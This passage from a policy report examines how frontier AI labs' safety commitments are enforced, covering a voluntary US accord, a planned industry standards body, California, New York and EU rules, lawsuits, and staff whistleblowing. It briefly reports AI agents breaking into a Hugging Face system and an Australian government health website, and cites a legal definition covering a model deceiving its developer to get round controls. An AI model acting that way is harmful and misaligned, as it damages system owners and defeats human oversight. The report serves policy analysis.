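Each company can choose and pay its own auditor. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no test of their independence. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also sets no common testing method. Desai points out that a company could hire the same firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the major risks. The accord does not require anyone to publish the results, so the public may have only the company's word that it passed.

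It isn't clear who would object if a company missed a date. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found in October that the task force had no stated role in enforcing the accord. The task force has since obtained the deadlines, but Faisal reports that it will communicate with the companies through the industry's own Frontier Model Forum.

*Incumbent Advantage*, from AI Central, a blog critical of the big labs, argues that the accord asks for less than the labs had publicly demanded, which is true at least of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also argues that every signatory already had all four layers. That is doubtful, because SaferAI found in 2025 that most companies' safety frameworks contained nothing on internal audit. Even a weak accord could improve on that, and if one company named its auditor and published the audit's scope, the others would find it harder to stay silent.

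### The planned standards body

Someone still has to write the criteria for these audits. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

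The plan covers several of the accord's gaps. SAFA would accredit auditors, set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and work out what the labs' voluntary promises mean in practice, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. As of September, SAFA's founders had not decided whether it would test models itself, who could join or how it would divide the work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations.

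SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). But brokers dealing with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal regulator oversees FINRA itself. A voluntary body without government backing would have much less power over a lab that disliked its rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

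The founders will also need to keep SAFA independent of the people it accredits. 李 reports that the possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes would bring relevant experience, but METR might seek accreditation itself. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to inspect the auditors. Its board would come largely from outside both industries, and the government would approve its standards.

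### What the laws require

In some places, the law already requires more than the accord does. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them.

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice (safety chapter) |
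|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; the framework duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that sign, if their models pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP) |
| What must they publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports where necessary; the EU's AI Office gets fuller versions |
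| How soon must they report incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | No | No general audit, but outside evaluators must test models, with exceptions |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
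| Is it an offence to break one's own framework? | Yes, a civil one | Yes, a civil one | Not in itself, but the AI Office can enforce the underlying duties |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028.

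SB 53 also covers some of what happens before a model's release. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, but a false summary could be evidence in a later case.

The incident deadlines are less strict than they look, because they apply only to events that meet the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the episode shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began in a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI would have had grounds to argue that it didn't count. The EU code covers the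 break-in more clearly, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

In November 2026 Australia announced plans for compulsory safety frameworks, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports and "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It has not published a draft law or said which companies the law would cover. In the US, the White House proposed in March to override state AI laws without creating federal requirements for safety frameworks or outside verification, as Gallagher notes. If Congress agreed, the state laws could lose much of their force.

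### Enforcement so far

The closest thing to a public test case under SB 53 is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Fortune reported that month that the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards the company's framework required, and that OpenAI denied it. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, so a watchdog can't take its allegation to court under that law.

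AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, said on September 30 that it is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies disclosed and contained incidents involving their agents. The FTC plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR. Their testimony could establish facts that no voluntary evaluator can, because companies can't simply ignore a legal demand the way they can turn down METR's questions.

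Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until third parties approved its guardrails. thezvi reports that some commentators doubted the request could survive a free speech challenge, and that OpenAI offered to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to block five companies from further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that their suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices.

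These lawsuits are mostly about harm to consumers or danger to the public, so a verdict may reveal little about whether a lab followed its safety framework. They could still help people checking a lab's promises, because each side can demand documents from the other, and some of these become public.

Governments can also investigate without a lawsuit. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, Australia ordered a rapid review and called the company's disclosure inadequate. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider compulsory reports, with deadlines, on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents caused by agents.

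### How staff can expose a breach

Employees can often see what an auditor would need months to find. An engineer knows whether a large training run is under way during a declared pause, and a safety researcher knows whether a review took place before or after staff got access to the model. They can report a breach to a manager, an internal hotline, the board, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist. Brundage and colleagues propose paying a bounty to anyone who reveals undeclared computing.

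SB 53 protects some of these reports. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Contracts can't forbid such reports. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

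The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who noticed an undeclared run might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection also covers only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem, so it excludes reports to journalists and outside evaluators such as METR.

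The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect a wider range of workers, including contractors, but protect disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

Private agreements can discourage staff from reporting breaches even when the law would protect them. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity under the company's exit agreements if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped those terms after Vox reported on them.

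### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

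The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have shared something that a written policy prohibited, and OpenAI might have enforced the policy more harshly because the information was embarrassing. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rule. METR may hold some of the messages, so OpenAI could let METR say what it received and whether that was more than it needed.

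Whoever is right, the dispute has exposed a gap in the promise of embedded evaluators. Even with an employee's access, evaluators depend on conversations with employees, who will say less if they think they could be fired for a mistake. A lab could fix much of this with a short written rule that names the evaluators, lists any off-limits subjects and allows staff to discuss everything else with them. SB 53 might not protect such conversations by itself, since METR isn't one of the recipients it lists.

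### Whether legal force is enough

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers follow their safety frameworks, but legal enforcement doesn't fully solve the problem of broken promises, because each developer writes its own framework. This makes precise promises legally riskier than vague ones. xAI, for example, set a numerical limit on dishonesty, so outsiders could see that it had released a model well over the limit. Under SB 53, a similar breach could lead to a penalty, while a rival that had only promised to "consider" honesty would not face that risk.

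A weak standard limits both audits and whistleblowers, because neither can identify a breach of a rule that doesn't exist. For example, the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 defines levels of risk but, according to Gallagher, attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against the framework because it is easy to comply with.

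SB 53's fines are also small. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn the maximum penalty for one violation in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine on $20 billion of turnover would be $600 million, which a company would find harder to treat as a business expense.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed standards may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which standards are best. A badly chosen rule could force labs to keep running an obsolete test while a new danger went unexamined. Anthropic's use of two documents also has some merit, because the company would probably promise less in its voluntary policy too if breaking any part of it could bring a fine.

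SB 53 also lists subjects that every framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. So even if Anthropic's voluntary policy isn't binding, the company could be liable for lying about whether it followed the policy. A law like this is reasonably good at making labs honest about their policies, but it doesn't make them adopt ambitious ones.

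To do that, somebody other than the labs has to set a minimum. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an independent nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government chooses the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to find ways of achieving them. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare a company's practices with the best in the industry as well as with its own policy. These designs leave the technical details to specialists, which answers much of Ball's objection, but the specialists still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. If they haven't by 2028, Illinois's auditors may have little to test companies against except the companies' own documents.

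A legal minimum or waiting period that applied to every lab would also mean that no lab had to pause alone. It would reduce the legal risk of cooperating too. Competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may be accused of breaking antitrust law, but thezvi notes that companies carrying out a legal requirement don't face that problem.
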